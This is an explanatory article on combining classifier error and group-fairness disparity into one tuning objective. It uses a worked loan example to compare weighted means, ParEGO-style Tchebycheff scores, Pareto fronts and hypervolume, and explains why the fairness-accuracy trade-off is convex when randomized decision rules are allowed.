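# Combining accuracy and group fairness into one search objective: weighted means and ParEGO

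## What is being optimised when a model must be both accurate and fair?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who probably won't. Machine learning produces classifiers from past cases with known outcomes. If a bank acts on a classifier's answers, it matters how often they are wrong and how far they differ between groups of people, such as men and women. A developer tuning the classifier wants both the error rate and the difference between groups to be low, but most tuning software accepts only one score per attempt, so the developer has to combine the two numbers. The simplest way is a weighted mean with fixed weights. ParEGO, an algorithm that Joshua Knowles published in 2006, draws new weights at every step and scores each attempt mainly by the worse of its two weighted numbers. Another approach keeps the numbers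 separate by setting a limit on unfairness and looking for the most accurate classifier within it.

### Why tuning is a black-box search

Before a learning algorithm can fit a model to data, someone has to make several choices. A decision tree, which classifies by a chain of yes-or-no questions, needs a maximum depth. A neural network needs a number of layers and a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's internal numbers. A complete set of these choices is a *configuration*, and searching for a good one is called tuning, or hyperparameter optimisation.

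The choice of hyperparameters can matter as much as the type of model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on product reviews in which logistic regression, an old and simple method, reached 91.56% accuracy after careful tuning. Two convolutional neural networks, the state of the art at the time, reached 91.58% and 92.22%.

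No formula gives a model's error from settings such as tree depth, so the only general way to evaluate a configuration is to train a model with it and count the mistakes on cases kept out of training. Franceschi and colleagues point out that the error may have flat stretches, sudden jumps and several separate low points as the settings change. Some settings aren't numbers, and some exist only when others take certain values (a network has a fourth layer to size only if it has at least four layers). Following the slope of the error downhill is therefore usually impossible, though it works for certain continuous settings under extra assumptions. The alternative is *black-box search*, which repeatedly picks a configuration, runs it and records the score.

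Each trial of the outer search is slow because it includes a full training run, which is itself an optimisation problem. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, a mid-sized image classifier that takes more than two hours to train on a small standard image dataset with one rented cloud machine. A hundred trials at that rate take over eight days. Exhaustive search is impractical, since five settings with ten values each make 100,000 configurations, which would take nearly 23 years on that machine. According to Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, problems of this kind typically allow only a few hundred trials, so it matters a great deal how each one is chosen.

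### Measuring the gap between groups

*Error* is the easy half. It is the share of wrong predictions, and lower is better.

Unfairness is the harder half to define, because people disagree about what should be equal. *Group fairness* means that some statistic should be the same for groups that differ in sex, ethnicity, age or a similar attribute, and its many versions use different statistics. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, calls an outcome *favourable* if it benefits the person, such as getting a loan, and a group *privileged* if it has a historical advantage.

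Take 1,000 past loans whose outcomes the bank already knows, 700 of them to the privileged group and 300 to the unprivileged group. A classifier that has never seen these cases decides whom it would have approved:

| | Privileged (700) | Unprivileged (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, and classifier approves (true positives) | 518 | 175 |
| Repaid, but classifier refuses (false negatives) | 42 | 25 |
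| Defaulted, but classifier approves (false positives) | 63 | 20 |
| Defaulted, and classifier refuses (true negatives) | 77 | 80 |

The mistakes are the 67 repayers it refuses and the 83 defaulters it approves. That makes 150 in 1,000, an error of 0.15.

For the gaps, three rates are enough. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the classifier approves: 581 of 700, or 0.83, for the privileged group and 195 of 300, or 0.65, for the unprivileged one. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of repayers that it approves: 518 of 560 (0.925) against 175 of 200 (0.875). The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of defaulters that it approves: 63 of 140 (0.45) against 20 of 100 (0.20). With the subscripts *u* and *p* for the unprivileged and privileged groups, the common measures, in the form that the documentation of AIF360 gives them, are these:

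- **Statistical parity difference** = selection rate_u − selection rate_p. Here it is 0.65 − 0.83 = −0.18.
- **Equal opportunity difference** = TPR_u − TPR_p. Here it is 0.875 − 0.925 = −0.05.
- **Equalised odds** is the condition that both TPR and FPR are equal across groups. The usual measure of its violation is the larger of the two absolute gaps, max(|FPR_u − FPR_p|, |TPR_u − TPR_p|). Here it is max(0.25, 0.05) = 0.25.
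- **Average odds difference** = ½ [(FPR_u − FPR_p) + (TPR_u − TPR_p)]. Here it is ½ (−0.25 − 0.05) = −0.15.

The same 1,000 decisions have a gap of 0.05, 0.15, 0.18 or 0.25, depending on the measure. Most of the unfairness in this table is among defaulters. The classifier approves loans for 45% of privileged defaulters and 20% of unprivileged ones. Equal opportunity difference leaves out defaulters, so it gives the smallest gap.

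A signed difference is awkward to minimise because −0.18 is lower than zero but a worse result. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2021) takes the absolute value of each gap, which works for measures built on a single rate. Average odds difference combines two gaps, and a contributor to Fairlearn, another open-source fairness library, pointed out on GitHub that they can cancel out in AIF360's version. Suppose a classifier's approval rate is five percentage points lower for unprivileged repayers than for privileged ones, and five points higher for unprivileged defaulters than for privileged ones. Its average odds difference is zero, so an optimiser would treat it as perfectly fair. AIF360 also has a version that takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, which gives 0.05 for the same classifier. This version is safer for a search, because a search will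 find classifiers whose gaps cancel out if they exist.

From here on, *disparity* means the size of the gap, so zero is parity. In the worked example, it is the average of the two absolute gaps, so the classifier in the table has a disparity of 0.15.

The choice of fairness measure can't be left to the software. Statistical parity (also known as demographic parity) is calculated without using data on who repaid. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that a perfect predictor cannot satisfy this measure when the groups differ in their true rates. In the table, 80% of the privileged group and about 67% of the unprivileged group repaid, so a classifier that made no mistakes would still have a statistical parity difference of −0.13, although its equal opportunity and odds gaps would be zero. Whether this counts against statistical parity depends on why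 the repayment rates differ. If the records are a product of past discrimination, reproducing them accurately is a poor definition of fairness.

Wilms and Heitz (2026) note in *Fairness vs Performance* that most fairness criteria can't be satisfied at the same time, so a developer has to choose among them. They regard that choice as partly philosophical. What follows assumes the choice has been made.

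### Six candidates

Suppose a developer has trained six configurations on the same loan data, with these results. The last two columns show the results rescaled.

| Candidate | Error | Disparity | Error, rescaled | Disparity, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
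| F | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

B is the classifier from the confusion table above. The numbers are invented, but a spread in disparity among configurations is realistic, since Perrone and colleagues found that tuning alone changes disparity.

E approves everybody, so its selection rate, TPR and FPR are all 1 in both groups and every gap is zero on every measure above. Its error is 0.24 because 240 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer is useless for making decisions, yet no classifier can score better on these fairness measures. Weerts and colleagues warn more generally that parity measures constrain only the difference between groups. A model can equalise false positive rates by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone.

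F is easy to discard because B has both a lower error (0.15 against 0.19) and a lower disparity (0.15 against 0.16). One configuration *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, so B dominates F, as does C. None of the other five dominates another, because each step down the table from A to E lowers disparity and raises error. The configurations that no other configuration dominates make up the *Pareto front*, here A, B, C, D and E.

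Dominance is a weak test, but applying it doesn't require deciding how much accuracy a given amount of fairness is worth. A bank that used F would have a hard time defending it to anyone, whatever their values. Wilms and Heitz connect this to discrimination law, where the outcome of a lawsuit can depend on whether the decision maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality. This was plainly possible for a bank using F, but is a matter of judgement for one using A. Moving from A to B adds one mistake per hundred applicants and reduces the disparity by three percentage points.

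The rescaled columns put both objectives on a range from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest value on the front and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. C's error becomes (0.18 − 0.14) / (0.24 − 0.14) = 0.40. Rescaling doesn't change dominance, but it can mislead when the two numbers are combined into a single score.

The true front may contain infinitely many configurations, and a search with a few hundred trials finds an approximation to it. Researchers mostly compare these approximations by their *hypervolume*, where larger is better. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. Researchers fix a reference point that is worse than everything on the front, then measure the region of outcomes that are no worse than this point and that at least one found configuration equals or beats on both objectives.

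Take (0.25, 0.20) as the reference point and cut the region into vertical strips, one for each candidate. A's strip runs from its own error, 0.14, to B's, 0.15, and has a height of 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. The other strips work the same way, and E's runs to the reference point:

| Strip | Width (error) | Height (disparity) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
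| C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.0016 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.0044 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| Total | | | 0.0097 |

F adds nothing to the hypervolume because the region it beats is already inside the region B beats. A search that missed D would have a hypervolume of 0.0085 instead of 0.0097, so hypervolume reflects gaps in the front as well as distance from it.

The weakness of hypervolume is that it depends on the reference point. Moving that point from (0.25, 0.20) to (0.30, 0.20) doubles the hypervolume of the same five classifiers to 0.0197, and the whole increase comes from E, the useless one. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only when they share a reference point, and a reference point far from the front can make the extremes of the front look more valuable than they are.

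### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next trial

If the search ignores disparity and minimises only error, the crude approach is random search, which tries configurations at random until the budget runs out. Bayesian optimisation instead uses the results so far to decide which configuration to try next. According to Frazier, the idea goes back to work by Kushner, Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1960s and 1970s. Jones and colleagues popularised it in 1998, and it spread through machine learning after 2012.

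It begins with a handful of initial trials, often at random, to get a first impression of the whole range of configurations.

Next it fits a *surrogate model* to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which is based on the assumption that similar configurations get similar scores. For each configuration *x*, it produces a bell curve of plausible scores with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The curve is narrow near configurations the search has already tried and widens farther away from them. Evaluating the surrogate takes a tiny fraction of the time of a training run, so the optimiser can evaluate it at thousands of configurations before choosing one to train.

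The optimiser must then choose which configuration to try next. Franceschi and colleagues point out that picking the one with the lowest predicted error typically gets the search stuck in a mediocre spot near earlier successes. Picking the most uncertain configuration wastes trials on regions where everything is bad. The most common compromise is *expected improvement*, which Frazier derives from a thought experiment in which you have one trial left and must then hand over the best configuration you have tried. If the best score so far is f* and the last trial scores f(x), your gain is f* − f(x) when that is positive and zero otherwise, because you can fall back on the old best. You don't know f(x) before the trial, but the surrogate gives a bell curve for it, and averaging the gain over that curve gives the expected improvement.

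The average has a closed form, which both Franceschi and colleagues and *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) give for the case where lower scores are better:

EI(x) = E[max(f* − f(x), 0)] = (f* − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), where z = (f* − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Expected improvement rises when the predicted score gets better or the prediction gets less certain.

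Suppose the best error so far is 0.15. For one untried configuration, the surrogate predicts an error of 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so z = 1 and the expected improvement is 0.01 × 0.841 + 0.01 × 0.242 ≈ 0.0108. For another, it predicts 0.16, which is worse than the current best, but with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then z = −0.25 and the expected improvement is −0.01 × 0.401 + 0.04 × 0.387 ≈ 0.0115. The second configuration has a slightly higher expected improvement because, although it probably won't beat 0.15, it could do so by a large margin.

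The optimiser trains a model with the chosen configuration, adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and chooses the next configuration, repeating until the budget runs out. The thought experiment assumed that only one trial remained, so the rule is not obviously the best one when many remain. Frazier makes the same point and adds that attempts to plan several trials ahead have not yet been worth the extra computation in practice.

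The time to refit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, which rules it out beyond a few thousand. It also works poorly in search spaces with many categories and conditional settings, where random forests and other surrogates can do better. Search guided by a surrogate is sequential by nature, whereas random search can use a hundred machines at once with no loss.

Still, Bayesian optimisation tends to beat random search when each trial takes a lot of computation. Franceschi and colleagues tuned two settings of XGBoost, a popular tree-based learner, on a marketing dataset. Bayesian optimisation consistently found better configurations than random search over 50 repetitions with different random seeds. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021), which analyses an open competition held in 2020, reports the same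 advantage and calls it decisive.

### Two scores, one slot

Measuring disparity takes almost no extra work, because the developer can calculate it from the same predictions used to calculate the model's error, provided they know which group each person belongs to. Fitting a second surrogate to the disparity scores is not a problem either.

Expected improvement is measured from f*, the best result so far, but with two objectives there may be no single best result. Suppose the trials so far have produced A, with error 0.14 and disparity 0.18, and D, with error 0.20 and disparity 0.09. Neither dominates the other, so there is no f* and expected improvement can't be calculated. Suppose the next trial produced C, with error 0.18 and disparity 0.12. C is fairer but less accurate than A, and more accurate but less fair than D. Whether C is an improvement, and how large, depends on an exchange rate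 between error and disparity, which the data don't provide.

An ordinary black-box optimiser accepts one number per trial, but every trial here produces two. Any rule that turns the two into one is a *scalarisation*, and the choice of rule affects which of A, B, C, D and E the search can find. Franceschi and colleagues describe some specialised methods that avoid scalarisation. One family replaces improvement in the score with growth in the hypervolume, and another picks trials for how much they reveal about where the front lies.

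## What does a weighted mean find, and what does it miss?

The simplest scalarisation multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

score(x) = w × error(x) + (1 − w) × disparity(x), with w between 0 and 1

The search then looks for the configuration with the lowest score. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a chat interface for problems with several objectives, traces the method to Zadeh in 1963. On the rescaled values from the loan example, the six candidates score as follows at three different weights:

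| Candidate | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | **0.30** |
| B | 0.61 | **0.47** | 0.32 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| E | **0.30** | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

E has the best weighted mean when w is below about 0.48, B when w is between there and 0.625, and A when w is above 0.625. C and D aren't best at any weight, although both are on the Pareto front.

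### A line sliding towards the origin

Each candidate is a point on a plot with error on the horizontal axis and disparity on the vertical axis. All points with the same score c lie on the line w × error + (1 − w) × disparity = c, which has a slope of −w/(1 − w). At w = 0.5 the line falls one unit for every unit it moves to the right, and a larger w makes it steeper. Lowering c slides the line towards the origin without changing its slope. Minimising the score means sliding the line as far as it will go while it still touches an attainable point. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) illustrates this for a smooth front, where the final line is tangent to the front at the winning point.

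If both weights are positive, the configuration with the lowest score is always on the Pareto front. Suppose x has the lowest score, but another configuration y dominates it. Then y has no higher error and no higher disparity than x, and at least one is strictly lower. Multiplying both comparisons by the positive weights and adding them gives score(y) < score(x), which is a contradiction. So a dominated configuration such as F can't have the lowest score at any weight strictly between 0 and 1.

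The proof fails at w = 0 and w = 1 because one of the objectives drops out. A classifier that refuses every loan has a disparity of zero, just like E, but its error is 0.76 because 760 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid. At w = 0 the two tie, so an optimiser could return either. Any positive weight on error breaks the tie in favour of E. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) gives the general result that, with a zero weight, the winner is only guaranteed not to be beaten on every objective at once.

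### The weight as an exchange rate

Even at a weight of 0.5, one percentage point of error counts as much as 1.8 points of disparity, because each objective is rescaled by its range on the front. Errors span 10 points (0.14 to 0.24) and disparities span 18 (0 to 0.18), so one point is a tenth of the error range but an eighteenth of the disparity range. With a weight of w on error, one point of error counts as much as 1.8 × w/(1 − w) points of disparity, which is 3 points at w = 0.625.

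Each step along the front has its own price, set by the classifiers that exist:

| Step | Error added (points) | Disparity removed (points) | Disparity removed per point of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| C to D | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| D to E | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |

Moving from A to B removes a lot of disparity for little added error. The step from B to C removes only one point of disparity per point of added error, the lowest ratio in the table, and the steps from C to D and from D to E each remove more. A developer who accepts the step from B to C would therefore accept the next two as well and end up at E. A developer who rejects the step from B to C might still move from B straight to E, because the whole move removes 1.67 points of disparity per point of added error. No fixed trade-off rate between error and disparity makes C or D the best place to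 stop.

People may not want to trade accuracy for lower disparity at a fixed rate. A bank might be willing to give up a lot of accuracy to bring disparity below 0.10, but very little to reduce it further. That bank would choose D, and no value of w expresses its preference. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, warns that weights are hard to choose without extensive prior knowledge of the problem. One reason, as the loan example shows, is that a weight's effect depends on how much accuracy is lost for each reduction in disparity along the front, which the developer doesn't know before the search.

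### Why C and D never win

On a straight line from B to E, the disparity is 0.10 at C's error of 0.18 and 0.067 at D's error of 0.20. C has a disparity of 0.12 and D has 0.09, so both lie above the line, in a dent in the front. Any line of equal score through C can be moved closer to the origin and still touch B or E.

C scores lower than B only if w is below 0.357, and lower than E only if w is above 0.526, so no weight makes C score lower than both. The same is true of D, which would need w to be below 0.40 and above 0.556.

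A point on the Pareto front is *supported* if it minimises the weighted mean for some w, and *unsupported* otherwise. *ParetoChat* describes supported points geometrically. They lie on the boundary of the convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the attainable points. A, B and E are supported, and C and D are unsupported.

A weighted mean can reach the entire front if the front is convex, meaning it has no dents. More exactly, consider the region containing all attainable outcomes and every outcome that is worse than one of them. If the straight line between any two points in this region stays inside it, every point on the front minimises the weighted mean for some w. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why the method can be relied on to reach all parts of the front only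 in the convex case.

De Weer and colleagues note that convexity is guaranteed if the set of allowed settings and every objective are convex. Hyperparameter tuning doesn't meet this condition, since some settings are categories or whole numbers and the error can jump as they change. Real fronts of accuracy and fairness may still have no dents, and finding out whether they do takes experiments.

How much a weighted mean misses depends on the shape of the front. In the loan example, a full sweep of weights finds only A, B and E. B's strip of the hypervolume then stretches from B's error to E's, with an area of 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045. The total hypervolume is 0.0067, compared with 0.0097 for the full front, so the sweep misses almost a third of it.

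*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that if the whole front bulges away from the origin, a weighted mean can find only its two ends. The textbook therefore calls the method problematic when the shape of the front is unknown. For accuracy and fairness, one of those ends may be a classifier like E that gives everyone the same answer.

Supported points can still be hard to find when the front is perfectly straight. Every point on such a front is supported, but they all tie for the best score at the same weight, where the line of equal score runs parallel to the front. At any other weight, one of the ends scores best. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) proves that on a front of this kind, even infinitely many weights produce at most three different points if each weight returns one solution.

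*Scalarizing Functions in Bayesian Multiobjective Optimization* (Chugh, 2019) compared 15 scalarisations for Bayesian optimisation on standard test problems, with 21 runs of up to 300 trials for each. One measure was the average distance from points on the true front to the nearest point found, where lower is better. On the two-objective version of DTLZ2, whose front bulges away from the origin, the weighted sum had a distance of 0.19. The Tchebycheff score, which uses the larger of the two weighted objectives, had 0.04. On another problem, DTLZ7, the two did about the same, with 0.22 for the weighted sum and 0.25 for the Tchebycheff score.

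Neither the weighted sum nor the augmented Tchebycheff score that ParEGO uses had the best result in any of the 64 combinations of problem and number of objectives. The experiment is therefore better evidence against weighted sums on non-convex Pareto fronts than for any particular replacement.

### Even weights, uneven points

Even on a convex front, evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced trade-offs. Consider a front where disparity = 0.01/error, with both running from 0.01 to 1. It drops steeply, bends sharply near (0.1, 0.1) and then flattens out. Setting the slope of the front equal to the slope of the line of equal score gives the winning error for each weight:

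error = 0.1 × √((1 − w)/w)

The nine weights 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 give errors of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03. All nine points are near the bend, and none are on the long stretch with errors between 0.3 and 1 or the matching stretch with high disparity. This happens because each weight selects a point by the slope of the front, and the slope changes quickly at a sharp bend.

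De Weer and colleagues found the same pattern in engineering. They designed a beam, fixed at one end, to use little material and bend little under a load. With 100 evenly spaced weights, the designs bunched together in some places and left large gaps in others, including one where the best design changed from having one internal hole to three. Their solver caused part of this, because it follows slopes downhill and can end up in a different family of designs after a tiny change in the weights.

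The weighted sum lost little in that case. With 20 points per method, it covered a hypervolume of 0.4629, and the best alternative tested covered 0.4681, about 1% more. That alternative, which is related to the Tchebycheff score, scores a design by its worse objective, measured along a chosen direction. In another of the paper's experiments, where the same beam had to resist two different loads, the front had a dent. The weighted sum left a gap there and clustered points at the nearby bend.

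In the loan example, eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 would return just three classifiers: E for the five weights up to 0.4 (assuming the tie at 0 is broken in its favor), B for 0.5 and 0.6, and A for the other four. The University of Milan's lecture notes *Decision Methods and Models* describe this as typical of problems with finitely many solutions. A supported solution is often optimal for a whole region of weights, while no weight makes an unsupported solution optimal.

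### One weight, many runs, or new weights at every step

The simplest way to use a weighted mean is to fix w and run one search. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) does this by maximising α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness, where higher scores are better and α is the relative importance of performance. Many methods that build fairness into training also amount to a weighted sum, according to *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020). A search with one fixed weight targets one point on the front.

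A developer who wants to see more of the front can run a separate search for each of several weights. Eleven searches of 100 trials each, at two hours per trial, would take one machine about three months, but the searches don't depend on each other's results, so they can run at the same time on different machines. *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) points out this advantage, but also notes that scalarisation often fails to cover the whole front.

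The weights for a sweep can come from a regular grid or from random draws. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) discusses the trade-offs between the two. With only two objectives, choosing each weight based on earlier results is more efficient, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) takes this approach. In the loan example, a developer could first find the two ends, A and E. The line through them on the rescaled graph corresponds to w = 0.5, and a search at that weight finds B. The line through A and B corresponds to w = 0.625, and the line through B and E to w ≈ 0.48. Searches at these weights find nothing below either line, so the developer can stop after five searches instead of eleven, provided each one found its minimum, although the five searches still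 miss C and D.

The third option is to draw new weights at random before every trial of a single search. *A Flexible Framework for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization using Random Scalarizations* (2018) tests this approach with weighted sums and with Tchebycheff scores. Old models don't need retraining, because the optimiser can store each trial's error and disparity and recalculate the scores when the weights change. All the trials then contribute to one estimate of the front. But if the score is a weighted mean, the best possible outcome at every step is still a supported point, so random weights spread the search along the front without directing any of it into the dents.

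### Mean aggregation in SMAC3

SMAC3, an open-source tuning package from the AutoML research group, offers both a weighted mean and ParEGO. Its manual, *Multi-Objective Optimization*, lists the mean as the default in all its facades, which are ready-made set-ups for different kinds of search. So a developer who asks SMAC3 to minimise error and disparity without changing anything else gets a weighted mean.

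This option is called MeanAggregationStrategy. It accepts a list of weights and takes the plain average if none is given, according to AutoML's source code. The weights stay the same throughout the search because the function that runs at the start of each iteration does nothing for mean aggregation, according to AutoML's reference page *Aggregation strategy*. Under ParEGO, the weights change every time SMAC3 samples a new configuration, according to an older version of AutoML's *Multi-Objective Optimization*.

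Before averaging, SMAC3 rescales each objective as in the loan example, except that the lowest and highest values come from all the trials so far, including the bad ones. According to a comment in AutoML's code, this means that an old trial's combined score can change during a search. The amount of error that offsets a given amount of disparity changes too, even though the weights are fixed. A developer who keeps the default therefore accepts a trade-off between error and disparity without choosing it, and can't know what it is until the search is over.

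SMAC3 trains a single surrogate model on the combined score and uses that model to guide its choice of the next configuration. The run history keeps the original error and disparity of every trial, and SMAC3 returns the configurations on the Pareto front of everything it has tried. If C or D turned up among the early random trials, SMAC3 would return it too. The hypervolume of 0.0067 counts only the winners, so the hypervolume of the full run history may well be higher.

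The search would find other trade-offs by luck, though, because little in the objective steers it towards them. Suppose B is the best configuration so far, with a score of 0.467. The surrogate predicts 0.46 for one untried configuration and 0.55, which is D's score, for another. Both predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05. Expected improvement is about 0.023 for the first and 0.001 for the second, so the optimiser will choose the first, which resembles B. In *What Makes an Effective Scalarising Function for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimisation?*, Stock-Williams, Chugh and colleagues (2021) call it an unfortunate side effect of combining a weighted mean with expected improvement that the search heads in a single direction through the space of objectives.

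Developers who want the entire front from SMAC can use the extension from *MO-SMAC* (Rook, Benjamins and colleagues, 2025). It chooses trials by how much they are likely to increase the hypervolume.

### What the weighted mean does well

A search with fixed weights suits a developer who wants a single trade-off. If the bank knows that it values one point of error as much as two points of disparity, information about the rest of the front is of little use to it, and a fixed weight puts all of a 100-trial budget into the trade-off it wants. Fixstars' *Multi-objective optimization*, a manual page for the optimiser Amplify-BBOpt, similarly recommends the approach when the weights are settled in advance, because a surrogate fitted to a weighted sum becomes specialised for those weights.

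The method is also easy to use, because any single-objective optimiser can run it without modification and the developer can explain the score to a manager in one sentence. Stock-Williams and colleagues note that scalarising in general reduces computation, since it requires fitting one surrogate instead of several and avoids the demanding integrals that hypervolume-based methods require.

A weighted mean gives the surrogate a smoother target than a maximum does. Suppose that raising a setting from 0 to 1 increases the error linearly from 0 to 1 and decreases the disparity linearly from 1 to 0. With equal weights, the mean stays at 0.5. The maximum falls until the setting reaches 0.5 and then rises, forming a sharp corner that smooth surrogates fit poorly. Another advantage of the mean is that if two independent Gaussian processes model error and disparity, any weighted mean of them is also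 a Gaussian process, while their maximum is not.

The combined score is smooth, but it loses information. At w = 0.5, A and E both score exactly 0.50, although A is the most accurate classifier on the front and E approves everybody. A surrogate trained on the combined score gets the same value for both, with no information about how they differ in accuracy and fairness. Stock-Williams and colleagues report that methods with a single surrogate usually run faster but perform worse than those with one surrogate per objective, and they attribute the worse performance to details that the combined score hides.

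A few weighted means may still be enough for a first look at the front. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019) used them to trade the reliability of ceramic parts against their cost. It acknowledges the missing points and the uneven spacing, but considers the method well suited to producing a rough approximation efficiently.

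## Is the trade-off between accuracy and group fairness convex?

If the developer may use randomized decision rules, the lowest attainable error is a convex function of disparity for the most common fairness measures, and weighted means can in principle reach every point on that curve. Convexity is not guaranteed when a tuner has to return one of a few hundred deterministic models, and the front can then have dents like the one that contains C and D.

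### Mixing two classifiers

Suppose the bank chooses at random for each applicant, using B with probability 0.6 and E, which approves everybody, with probability 0.4. The expected error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.186. E has no gaps, so the mixture's gaps are 60% as large as B's: 0.15 instead of 0.25 among defaulters, and 0.03 instead of 0.05 among repayers. The disparity is therefore 0.09. This mixture is better than D, which has the same disparity but an error of 0.20. Using B with probability 0.8 and E with probability 0.2 gives an error of 0.168 and a disparity of 0.12, which improves on C in the same way.

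Changing the probabilities moves the mixture along the straight line from B to E, which lies below the dent. Mixing A with B covers the rest of the front. With the same reference point as before, the three supported classifiers and their mixtures have a hypervolume of at least 0.0136, compared with 0.0097 for all five classifiers without mixing. A bank that is willing to choose between classifiers at random loses nothing if its search misses C and D.

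### Why the best possible curve is convex

Mixing works because error and the usual gaps are averages over people. Let f be the probability that a decision rule approves a given applicant, and let p be the probability that this applicant repays. An ordinary classifier has f equal to 0 or 1 for everyone. Approving the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p and refusing is a mistake with probability p, so

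error = average of [f(1 − p) + (1 − f)p] = average of p + average of f(1 − 2p)

In the loan data, where the average of p is 0.76, setting f to 1 for everyone gives 0.76 + 1 − 1.52 = 0.24, which is E's error. The average of p is the same for every rule, and the rest of the error is linear in f, so the error of a mixture of two rules is the weighted average of their errors.

The rates behind most fairness measures are also linear in f. A group's selection rate is the average of f over the group. Its true positive rate is the average of f × p divided by the average of p, and its false positive rate has 1 − p in place of p. No decision rule can change these denominators, because they depend only on how many people in the group repay. The signed gaps between groups are differences between these rates, so they are linear in f too. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove this in *Bayes-Optimal Fair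 Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*.

Disparity is the absolute value of a gap, so the disparity of a mixture of two classifiers is never larger than the weighted average of their disparities. It can be smaller. If one classifier favours the privileged group by 0.10 and the other favours the unprivileged group by 0.10, an even mixture has no gap. The same bound holds for the average or the maximum of several absolute gaps.

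Now let T(δ) be the lowest error of any rule whose disparity is at most δ. Take the best rule for δ₁ and the best rule for δ₂, and use the first with probability t and the second with probability 1 − t. The mixture has an error of tT(δ₁) + (1 − t)T(δ₂) and a disparity of at most tδ₁ + (1 − t)δ₂. The best rule at that disparity is at least as good as the mixture, so

T(tδ₁ + (1 − t)δ₂) ≤ tT(δ₁) + (1 − t)T(δ₂)

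which is the definition of a convex function. In practical terms, as Zeng and colleagues note, fairness gets more expensive as disparity falls: each further cut costs at least as much accuracy as the one before.

The bank may not need to approve anyone at random. If the repayment probabilities vary continuously, the best rule at each level of disparity can be deterministic, because moving a cut-off slightly has the same effect as approving a few borderline people at random. With coarse data, many people share the same probability, and the best rule may have to randomise among them. Zeng and colleagues also show that the gaps stay linear when the rule can't use group membership at decision time. The curve is still convex in that case, though it may lie higher.

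*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching result for weighted means. Under a continuity assumption, every classifier on the front minimises error + λ × gap for some λ. For statistical parity, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population, which is 0.7 in the loan example. A weighted mean with weight w on error corresponds to λ = (1 − w)/w, so without rescaling, all the trade-offs lie between w = 0.59 and w = 1. If a developer spread the weights evenly from 0 to 1, more than half of them would give the same outcome, the most accurate rule with exact parity.

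### Where the argument fails

Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. Both the number of approvals and the number of approved applicants who repay depend on the rule f, so the average of two rules' precisions generally differs from the ratio of their average counts.

B's precision is 518/581 = 0.892 for the privileged group and 175/195 = 0.897 for the unprivileged group, a gap of 0.006. E approves everyone, so its precision is each group's repayment rate, 0.80 and 0.667, and the gap is 0.133. An even mixture of B and E approves 640.5 privileged applicants on average, of whom 539 repay, and 247.5 unprivileged applicants, of whom 187.5 repay. Its precisions are therefore 0.842 and 0.758, a gap of 0.084. This is larger than 0.070, the average of the gaps for B and E, so the mixture lies above the straight line between them.

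The front for precision could be convex on a particular dataset, but it isn't guaranteed to be. The same is true of any measure conditioned on the decision, such as the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

### What the best rules look like

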